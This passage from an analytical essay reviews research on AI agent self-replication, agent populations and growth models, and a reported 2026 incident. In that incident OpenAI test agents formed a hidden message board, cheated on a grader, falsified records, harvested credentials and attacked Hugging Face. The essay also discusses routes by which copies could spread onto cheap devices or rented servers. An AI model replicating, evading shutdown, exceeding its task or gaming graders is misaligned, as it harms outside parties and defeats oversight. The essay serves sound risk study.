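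Most of the remedies Wang and colleagues propose break the society's isolation. People or fixed rules could check the agents' output before training, the owner could return to an earlier version when behaviour drifts too far, or the agents could receive fresh data from outside. The argument assumes that none of this happens, so we can conclude little from it about a society whose owner regularly tests and corrects it.

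### Varying drives and numbers at once

Very few experiments vary the drives in a population and also let the agents reproduce. Most of the experiments described here held the number of agents fixed. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* let agents reproduce but did not mix groups with different drives. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, agents left successors, but the population stayed at 20 and all the original prompts described the same job.

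*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to combining the two. The researchers put 25 GPT-4o agents in a community with three factories. Each agent used up about one unit of resources a day and disappeared if it ran out. The agents could work, look for better workplaces, give resources away or attack one another. They could also increase the population through an action called "raise". The researchers used prompts to strengthen or remove one value at a time, chosen from a standard list of ten in psychology.

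The population quickly collapsed when no agent had benevolence, and survived but stayed small when every agent valued power. The researchers also gave these prompts to only 25%, 50% or 75% of the agents. The average population changed abruptly when about 25% lacked benevolence, or when about 75% valued power. Because the tested shares were 25 percentage points apart, the true turning points could be well above or below those values.

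A desire for power is close to a drive to gather resources, so this experiment is directly relevant to mixed populations. But its main measure, average population over time, shows whether a community survives, not which type of agent spreads within it. The design also left little room for rapid growth, because the factories could initially produce at most 25 units a day, enough for about 25 agents.

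A fuller experiment would start with known shares of task finishers, gatherers and copiers, let their numbers change, and record the total and the share of each type. It would need many more than 20 agents, because small populations lose types by chance. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random, populations that started with 20 lines of descent had an average of 6.7 left after 25 rounds, although no line had an advantage.

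## Tests of whether AI agents can copy themselves

In the simulated communities, an agent could reproduce by choosing an action from a list, but outside a simulation it has to get a second agent running on a real machine. An agent might be able to do that when told to but never do it otherwise. It might also copy itself readily but leave too few working copies to keep a population going. Researchers have most often tested whether agents can copy themselves, less often whether they tend to do so without being told, and hardly at all whether the number of copies keeps growing.

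### Copying on instruction

In April 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, an early baseline that divides self-replication into four kinds of work: obtaining resources, getting model weights, setting up a copy on another machine and keeping it running. They tested five leading models on 86 tasks and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models managed many of the parts and were improving fast.

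Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but passing required only a better than even chance of at least one success in ten tries. An agent that succeeds once in every 14 tries would pass. Separate tests of the parts are also weak evidence of whether an agent can complete a full replication. If a full replication took four steps and an agent succeeded at each half the time, it would complete one attempt in 16.

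In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University tested 32 AI systems on the whole process of copying themselves and reported that 11 could set up a working copy. One of the 11, which ran on the small model Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded 70% of the time. But the researchers gave the agents direct access to the machine that would hold the copy, so the task was mostly ordinary system administration.

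Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) removed that help in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a Palisade Research study published in May. An agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working model there, along with the software that makes it an agent. The table gives the share of runs that ended with a working copy.

| Model | What it copied | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as failures |
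|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |

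The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The highest success rate, 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, therefore measures how often it installed Qwen rather than a copy of itself. From then on the population would consist of Qwen agents, which succeed 19% of the time.

Success rates that exclude refusals measure what a model can do when it tries, but a population's growth depends on every attempt, including those that end in refusal. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and each new copy could refuse as well. Refusals offer limited protection, though, because anyone who wanted the copies to spread would look for wording that the model accepts. Most of the models had fewer than 50 runs without a refusal, so the gap between 19% and 33% could be due to chance, but the rise from 6% to 81% across three versions of Claude Opus, released within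 nine months, is too large for chance to explain.

Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the server in 64% of the runs it didn't refuse, more than three times as often as it produced a working copy, so breaking in was not the main obstacle. The servers were easy targets, though, and breaking in might be the main obstacle on better-protected ones.

Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make copies. They started new runs from successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B, and the success rate fell from 19% in the first generation to 9% in the second and 6% in the third. Each generation faced a different server, so the decline isn't good evidence that the copies were getting worse.

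In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B received a single prompt and, without further human help, started a chain of three copies on rented machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. If each link had the 33% success rate from the table, only about 4% of such chains would get that far, so the demonstration shows only that such a chain is possible. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes another test from this year, in which about 37% of full attempts succeeded.

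Low success rates don't rule out growth, since an agent that fails can try again. In the earlier model of agents that work alone, a population with a 6% success rate grows if each success adds one agent and fewer than 6% of agents disappear in the time an attempt takes. None of these tests measured how many would disappear.

### Copying onto cheap devices

Every copy in the Palisade tests needed at least one expensive data-centre processor, which data-centre operators can switch off. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) considered whether small models could spread across household devices instead. Based on several separate experiments, they expect such a population to double within days.

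In one test, a model with 9 billion parameters (weights) got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. In another, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the split model produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. That is very roughly the length of a short novel every two days.

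Only the third experiment covered the whole process. The researchers placed an agent on one of eight simulated devices and told it to spread to the rest. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller models could complete individual steps but couldn't combine them, while GLM-5.2, a large model with public weights, reached all eight devices in four of five trials. In the fifth trial, it reached seven. With so few trials, its true rate of complete success could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 96%.

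However, GLM-5.2 installed a separate model with 8 billion parameters rather than a copy of itself, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese account of the study. That smaller model would probably have failed to continue the process alone, since small models couldn't complete it. So none of the three experiments produced an agent that runs on cheap devices and can set up another of its own kind, because the models that can do this are still too large for those devices.

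Zhou and Freeman expect small models to close this gap by the end of 2026. They base this on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Small public models have steadily gained about 13.7 points a year on the index, but it measures general ability, and success at replication doesn't always rise smoothly with that. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both scored zero in the Palisade tests before GPT-5.4 reached 33%. Small models could therefore close the gap earlier or later than forecast.

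Nolan reports that copies that inherited notes from earlier small models set up a working model in up to 84% of attempts, compared with 45% for the first generation. The weights never changed, so the result fits Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's earlier argument that agents would evolve quickly because they can pass on what they learn. The 84% is the best result among later generations rather than their average, so it somewhat exaggerates the typical gain.

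### Copies that nobody asked for

An agent that can copy itself may not be inclined to. Air and colleagues told every agent to replicate, and they say they measured only capability. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead gave agents a routine job and counted the copies they made while doing it. It tested 21 models, treating versions with and without extended reasoning as separate models, and ran each one ten times in each of two scenarios.

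In both scenarios, the agent was one instance of a service on a cluster of shared machines, and it had permission to start more instances. In the load scenario, requests were arriving faster than the service could handle them, and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. In the removal scenario, an automatic process kept shutting down instances to save resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. Neither set of instructions mentioned copying.

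Zhang and colleagues recorded the overuse rate, the share of trials in which the agent made more copies than the job required. The load scenario required three instances, so an agent that started alone had to add two. The table gives the rates for some of the models.

| Model | Overuse rate, load | Overuse rate, removal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
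| Llama 3.1 405B | 40% | 30% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 30% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% |

Of the 21 models, 14 made too many copies at least once in the load scenario and 11 did in the removal scenario. A model's ability to copy itself was a poor predictor of whether it would make too many copies. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in every trial of the load scenario, but Claude always stopped at the two copies it needed, while Qwen added 6.6 on average.

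The overuse rate can hide rare but very large mistakes. GPT-4o made too many copies in only one of its ten load trials, but it made 38 copies in total. The other nine trials can account for at most 18 of them, so it made at least 20 in that one trial. Its average of 3.8 copies per trial is the same as that of Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning, which made too many copies in eight of ten trials. An owner who watched a few runs would probably notice that Qwen3-32B makes too many copies but not that GPT-4o sometimes does.

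An agent can end up with too many copies even if it has no drive to copy itself. Suppose a service needs three instances but has one, and a new instance takes five minutes to start working. An agent checks the load once a minute and adds an instance whenever the load is too high. By the time two new instances are working, the agent has started six. The agent follows its instructions at every step, and the surplus comes from the delay.

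The trial records contain similar mistakes. In one trial with extended reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen3-8B added an instance, saw no improvement and checked whether the new instance was running yet. Without extended reasoning, it tended to jump straight to a larger number of instances. In another trial, it expanded the wrong service to five instances and then ten, which could not have reduced the load on its own. In the removal scenario, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up three new instances, saw that the old ones were still disappearing and set up three more.

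Zhang and colleagues interpret the high rates in the removal scenario as a response to a threat to the agent's survival, but the agent's instructions could explain them more simply. The agent had to keep a service available while something kept removing it, and unlike in the load scenario, no reading returned to "healthy" when it had done enough. Zhang and colleagues counted the job as complete only if at least three new instances were running beyond the reach of the reductions. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could ask an agent to protect some other service from the same reductions. If it made just as many copies of that service, there would be no need to assume that the agent wanted to survive.

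The study also tested instructions that forbade the agent to use the cluster's resources. In the load scenario, this reduced the share of trials in which o4-mini copied itself from 90% to 20%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself altogether. Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning still copied itself in 90% of trials. According to the study's text, the Claude models complied perfectly, but its table shows Claude Sonnet 4 making the usual two copies in every trial. With an added threat to shut down agents that failed, o4-mini's rate was 30% instead of 20%, but this is a difference of one trial and isn't evidence that the threat had an effect.

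The apparent benefit of extended reasoning is also uncertain. It lowered Qwen3-8B's overuse rate from 70% to 50% in the load scenario, a difference of two trials in ten, and the study's tables are inconsistent about which version of Qwen3-32B did worse in the removal scenario. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to agents in use now. The finding that models rank differently in different scenarios is more likely to hold for newer agents, and it means a developer can't certify a model as restrained after testing it on only one kind of job.

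One agent made the decisions in these trials. If every new instance received the same instructions and permissions, each might detect the same overload and start copies of its own. In the load scenario, the copying would stop once the load fell, but in the removal scenario it could continue for as long as the owner kept removing instances. On machines the owner controls, a fixed limit on the number of instances would prevent most of the damage in either case.

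### Growth at a doubling time of three days

Suppose that a population of agents doubles every three days if none disappear, and that a fraction ℓ of them disappears each day. Starting from N₀ agents, the number after t days is

$$N(t) = N_0 \times 2^{t/3} \times (1 - \ell)^t$$

Three days is an assumption, but it fits the estimates in the Anthropic study. 虎嗅网's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026), another Chinese account, reports that the 26-billion-parameter model would need 71 to 150 hours to complete one set-up on TV boxes. Even if every attempt succeeded, its numbers could double no faster than about every three days. The 9-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51 hours. If 45% of its attempts succeeded, as in the first generation of models that left notes, its numbers would double every two to four days. These figures exclude the time needed to find a suitable device.

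Starting from 100 agents, the results are:

| Agents lost per day | Change in numbers | After 30 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Double every 3 days | 102,400 | 105 million |
| 10% | Double every 5.5 days | 4,300 | 188,000 |
| 20% | Double every 88 days | 127 | 161 |
| 25% | Halve every 12 days | 18 | 3 |

The population grows only if it loses less than 20.6% of its agents a day, or half of them every three days. Raising the daily loss rate from 10% to 20% reduces the population after 60 days from 188,000 to 161. Slower copying makes growth easier for defenders to stop. With a doubling time of six days, a loss of 10.9% a day would be enough.

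The growth in the first row can't continue for long. Criminals assembled Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, mostly cheap TV boxes. If each agent needs 15 boxes, two million boxes have room for about 133,000 agents, and a single agent that doubled every three days without losses would reach that number in about 51 days. Even then, the agents would have little computing power. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that all two million devices together would match about 40 high-end Nvidia H100 chips.

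Agents would lose devices even if nobody was looking for them, because people unplug their devices. If each device has a 1.5% chance of dropping out on a given day, a group of 15 has a 20% chance of losing at least one that day. If losing a single device were enough to stop an agent for good, these losses would almost cancel the growth. An agent that could fit on one device, or replace a missing one, would be much more likely to survive.

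No study has measured the loss rate for agents on a real network, how often an agent would find a device it could use, how often a set-up would succeed, or how many attempts an agent would make before it disappeared. The example also assumes that an agent is as likely to succeed alone as with others. If agents needed one another's help, there would be a critical population size, and one escaped agent would usually die out instead of doubling. Going from one agent to 133,000 takes 17 doublings, but the chain in the Palisade demonstration had three links, and copies might refuse, lose their instructions or break down over a longer chain.

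### How far test machines resemble real ones

Gregory Kurtzer, the chief executive of the software company CIQ, wrote on X that Anthropic's "experiment was engineered to succeed". Nolan reports that he objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had explicit instructions to spread and that the target machines needed no password. The objection about instructions is fair if someone takes the study as evidence that agents want to spread, but researchers testing whether agents can spread have to tell them to do it. The lack of passwords is a more serious problem because it removed a step at which many attempts would fail.

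The researchers largely agree that their tests were easier than real conditions. Saxton, Zhou and Freeman call their results an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Air and colleagues describe their servers as easy targets, each with one planted weakness and no layers of defence. Zhang and colleagues gave agents direct control of the cluster. They acknowledge that large companies restrict such permissions but argue that individual developers and small teams often don't.

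None of these rates can therefore stand in for the rate on a well-defended company network. But an agent can fail against most machines and still spread if enough badly protected ones remain, and the size of Kimwolf suggests there are plenty. The tests may also understate what current agents can do, because the strongest model Air and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.6, came out in February 2026, and several more capable ones have appeared since.

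For now, the limits of small models are probably better protection than the state of household devices. Saxton put a model with 1 billion parameters on the inexpensive computer that controls his lights, and it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list and didn't exist. This is one anecdote about a model much smaller than any in the Anthropic study, but it illustrates how far the smallest models are from carrying out a long technical task. Stanciuc notes that internet providers could also detect spreading agents, because the agents would have to send large files between devices that don't normally communicate.

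Developers have become less strict about self-replication while success rates have risen. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy originally listed autonomous replication as a reason for stronger safeguards, but that the 2026 version does not. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release. A single success rate was arguably never a good basis for such rules, because it leaves out losses. The ecological red teaming that Crawley and Tanaka propose would count them, but each generation takes three days, so following ten would take a month.

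## What has been seen among agents in use

A population of agents can also grow without copying if agents that are already running join it. In July 2026 about 1,200 agents at OpenAI formed such a group in less than a week, and roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two accounts of the incident came out on 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning.

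### How the agents found one another

OpenAI was running a test of cybersecurity skills called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of test software through one specified weakness and bring back a string of data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

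Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in an internal service that all the agents used to install software. On 8 July one of them left a request for help there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted on this improvised message board, and by 13 July its users had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% of the agents took part. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 unsolved ones, and agents with more room to reason were more likely to join. A safety test that used solvable tasks and gave agents little room to reason would probably have missed the behaviour.

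Agents had built a similar board before. During training in May, one left a note asking others for a missing file, and more notes followed. OpenAI wiped the notes when it rebuilt the service in early July, but a new board appeared within days. The model behind most of the later activity had been in training while the first board existed. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, so deleting the notes did not remove the habit. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The same thing happened in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, where selecting for results also brought in a trait that nobody had asked for.

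The agents soon divided up the work. About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes. The new agent called the founder its predecessor and coordinated hundreds of others, issuing about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. It also appointed recruiters, who persuaded agents that had nearly used up their budgets to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks but might teach the others something.

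METR judges that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. That supports Crawley and Tanaka's assumption that larger groups can do more, though nobody gave one agent the same total budget for comparison. The agents also often failed to coordinate. They overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and one invited objections to a risky plan but waited only about 40 seconds for them.

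### What the agents were after

The agents did not need to go to all this trouble. Within hours they had worked out how to derive the flags without doing the tasks, and submitting one would have earned full marks because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had obtained it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out more about this imagined grader. METR had an AI system label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment, allowing several reasons per agent.

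| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the software they were meant to break into | 25 |
| Help other agents or the group | 21 |

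Nearly all of these agents were still trying to pass the test. Two thirds also sought credentials or infrastructure, which are useful for many purposes, so task finishers had begun to act as gatherers. This fits the modest version of Omohundro's argument, since the goal OpenAI had set was enough to produce the behaviour without a separate drive to gather resources.

The agents' readiness to help others is harder to explain. They usually shared discoveries freely, and METR did not notice any that used the others' work without contributing. But agents that sacrificed themselves often thought they had little to lose. Many volunteers expected the grader to disqualify them anyway because they had already seen their flag, and one that still had a very large budget reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". OpenAI had also trained its models to work together on shared tasks.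 It lists agents adopting one another's goals as one of four patterns of misbehaviour that contributed to the incident.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. One agent asked whether it could email the owner of a dataset from a hijacked account, and a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

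These findings are less certain than the counts make them seem. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, analyse most of them. METR caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it was deceptive. The agents had also learned to falsify parts of their records, and at least 96 transcripts contain small tests of this. Those tests were aimed at the grader, and METR saw little sign that the agents tried to hide anything from people.

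### Many copies with one goal

This was barely a mixed population in the sense used here. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. As far as METR could tell, all of them had received the same kind of task. They became coordinators, recruiters, attackers or volunteers largely because they differed in how much budget they had left, what they had already seen and when they arrived. The incident is therefore strong evidence that a nearly uniform group can develop specialised roles and do serious harm, but it provides little evidence about what happens when task finishers, gatherers and copiers meet.

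The group also depended on OpenAI for new members, and it grew as OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of its members stopped running at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but doesn't know which one. Activity fell steeply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack only a week later.

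The material the agents left behind outlasted them. A later set of agents found the board and adopted its conventions. On 19 July, agents running on a different model recovered access keys that earlier agents had stored and used them to regain control of the service. Stopping every agent would not have been enough, because the next batch could start from the old notes.

### How much of Moltbook was the agents' own doing

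Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a far more varied membership. It opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum where only agents were supposed to write, but it is often unclear whether an agent or a person was behind a post. Meta bought it in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026). *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) cites the site's homepage for a count of over 2.8 million registered agents and notes that they had other jobs, such as working as personal assistants or coding agents.

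Each agent's owner wrote the files that defined it. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), these files set the agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules and stored its memory between sessions. The agents therefore had different instructions and probably different drives, although nobody has measured the drives.

Registrations greatly overstate the size of this population. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind 1.5 million claimed agents, an average of 88 each. In Li's two weeks of data, only 55,932 agents wrote anything, and 9,838 of them posted five times or more. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account that made 6,384 posts in 15 days, about one every three and a half minutes. A count of registered agents would therefore be a poor guide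 to which ones shaped the conversation.

Li used timing to separate agents that acted on their own from those that people were prompting. Most agents on Moltbook ran on a fixed schedule, typically every few hours, so an unattended agent should post at regular intervals. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length, and classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3% of the agents with enough posts were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

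The method probably undercounts autonomous agents, because an agent can wake on schedule and decide not to post. If an agent posts at random on a fraction p of its wake-ups, its score is the square root of 1 − p, which is below 0.5 only if p is more than three quarters. An unattended agent that posted on one wake-up in ten would score 0.95 and count as unclear. *Autoreflection* (2026) similarly objects that agents also post off schedule when somebody mentions them or when a laptop has been switched off. It describes three early agents whose posting no person could plausibly have kept up, but three selected cases can't show how common such agents were.

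Li's other main evidence comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which every owner had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing. This shows that irregular agents tended to have attentive owners, but attentive owners do not necessarily write their agents' posts.

The evidence is firmer on Moltbook's most famous episodes, in which agents appeared to found a religion, claim consciousness and declare hostility to humanity. Li traced six such phenomena to the first accounts that posted about them, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four showed signs of human involvement, one followed from the site's design and one was mixed. A security hole also let people post as any agent. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence that agents develop such ideas on their own.

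### Whether habits spread between agents

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents on Moltbook for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, converged on the norms of each community and enforced them. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts urging other agents to do something were common, and that risky ones were more likely than others to draw replies upholding norms. But it did not measure whether any agent did what the posts urged. Convergence is weak evidence that agents learned from each other, because agents that run on similar models and read the same site instructions may behave alike without any contact.

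Most exchanges on the site were too short to pass much on. In Li's data, 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. The features of an opening post also faded quickly. Li's reported half-lives imply that about 30% of those features remained after one reply in threads started by a person, and 38% in threads started by an autonomous agent.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on, and found that such ideas did spread from agent to agent in their experiments. Six agents shared a coding project, and one was instructed to promote an idea, such as the welfare of whales or the supremacy of AI. The researchers counted another agent as infected only if its own memory file ended up clearly advocating the idea. They suggest that on a site like Moltbook, where any post can reach any agent, flooding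 the site with automated posts might be an easier way to spread a goal than using such ideas.

Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones. The idea of AI supremacy infected agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 but not those running on Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Few agents became infected when the idea had to go through one agent to reach the others, and an idea that rarely survives a second step can't keep spreading. A short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all spread. A language model had rewritten these ideas over several generations to make them spread better. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

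Habits spread most clearly on OpenAI's board. At least two agents separately thought of a personal mailbox. The first mailbox never received a message, but the idea caught on after the second. METR found an agent that inspected another's mailbox, noted in its reasoning that this was a useful convention and made its own. After a case of mistaken identity on 13 July, one agent began signing its messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day at least 19 agents had published signing keys. These agents shared a model and a problem that the habits helped them solve, whereas most agents on Moltbook had little to gain from copying a stranger.

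### Personality self-replicators

An agent on Moltbook was mostly a few pages of text containing its instructions, habits and memories. The model that read them usually ran in a company's data centre. Such an agent may therefore have an easier way to replicate itself than the one examined in the laboratory tests. It could rent a server, download the same free software, copy its text files across and pay for access to the same model, without moving the model itself. People who worry about this possibility call such agents personality self-replicators.

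A copy of this kind needs no stolen weights and no powerful processor. It can run on a stronger model than any that fits on a household device, and it can switch to another company's model if the first company cuts it off. It also evolves easily, because an agent can edit the text before passing it on. But a new model may not behave like the old one. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cooperated at very different rates when they received the same "collective" attitude, so a personality that changes models could lose the drive that made it spread.

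Such agents would depend on money and on the companies that sell access to models. Suppose each agent spends $20 a day on its server and model and earns $5. Savings of $600 would keep one agent running for 40 days, but if it made 39 copies of itself, the money would last only one day. The population could grow only if the average agent earned or stole more than it spent. Model companies could also close the copies' accounts if they could tell the copies apart from ordinary customers.

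Parts of this process have already happened. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, ideas ended up in agents' memory and configuration files and survived after the rest of an agent's context was wiped. At OpenAI, the founder of the message board passed its notes to a successor, and other agents backed up their notes on the board in case their machines reset. But in both cases the text persisted in agents that people had already started. Nobody has shown the decisive step, in which an agent sets up and pays for a new agent that then does the same. Even the most worried people quoted in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report from 23 September, described agents sustaining themselves on the internet as something that could happen, not something that had.

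### Whether the agents had goals of their own

The computer scientist Vishal Misra told Ortutay that the agents in the OpenAI incident "did exactly what they were trained to do". In his view, they communicated because training had rewarded communication, and they escaped because the security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who advises OpenAI on risk, called the attack a case of negligence. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed".

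OpenAI's findings support much of what Misra says. OpenAI trained the main model for persistence and collaboration, and training sometimes rewarded cheating and unauthorised messages. But "exactly" goes too far, because the agents' instructions limited them to one specified weakness, and OpenAI trained its models to collaborate through an approved tool. Misra's explanation also concerns where the behaviour came from, and a tendency that training produced by accident can still be a drive and do as much damage as one that arose another way.

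The claim that the agents pursued goals nobody had set is also only partly right. OpenAI set the final goal of passing the test, and the agents chose to attack Hugging Face as a means to it. The best evidence that any agents pursued a further goal is that, according to OpenAI, some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and sought access and credentials for the group's sake. They might have been following other agents' requests, or they might have acquired a lasting drive to strengthen the group.

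Researchers could check whether the group was only a means to an end by repeating the test and telling the agents truthfully that the flag alone is enough. If the agents submitted it and stopped, the group was a means to an end, but if they went on collecting credentials and helping each other, they would have a goal that OpenAI had not given them. OpenAI had locked away the main model, so METR could not question it, but researchers could run this test on GPT-5.6 Sol. In related work, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they worked with the instructions and software that customers get. A tendency that depends so much on the setting looks less like a fixed drive, but a different setting could bring it back.

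A separate dispute is whether such a group could survive without a company to run it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute described how an agent could do this by renting or hacking outside computers until nobody could switch it off. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the prospect "completely unrealistic" because the smartest models need massive data centres and few places could host them. He is right about the largest models, but in Palisade's tests in May, smaller ones had already copied themselves to other machines. A personality self-replicator would not have to host a model, though it would need a paid account with a company that does.
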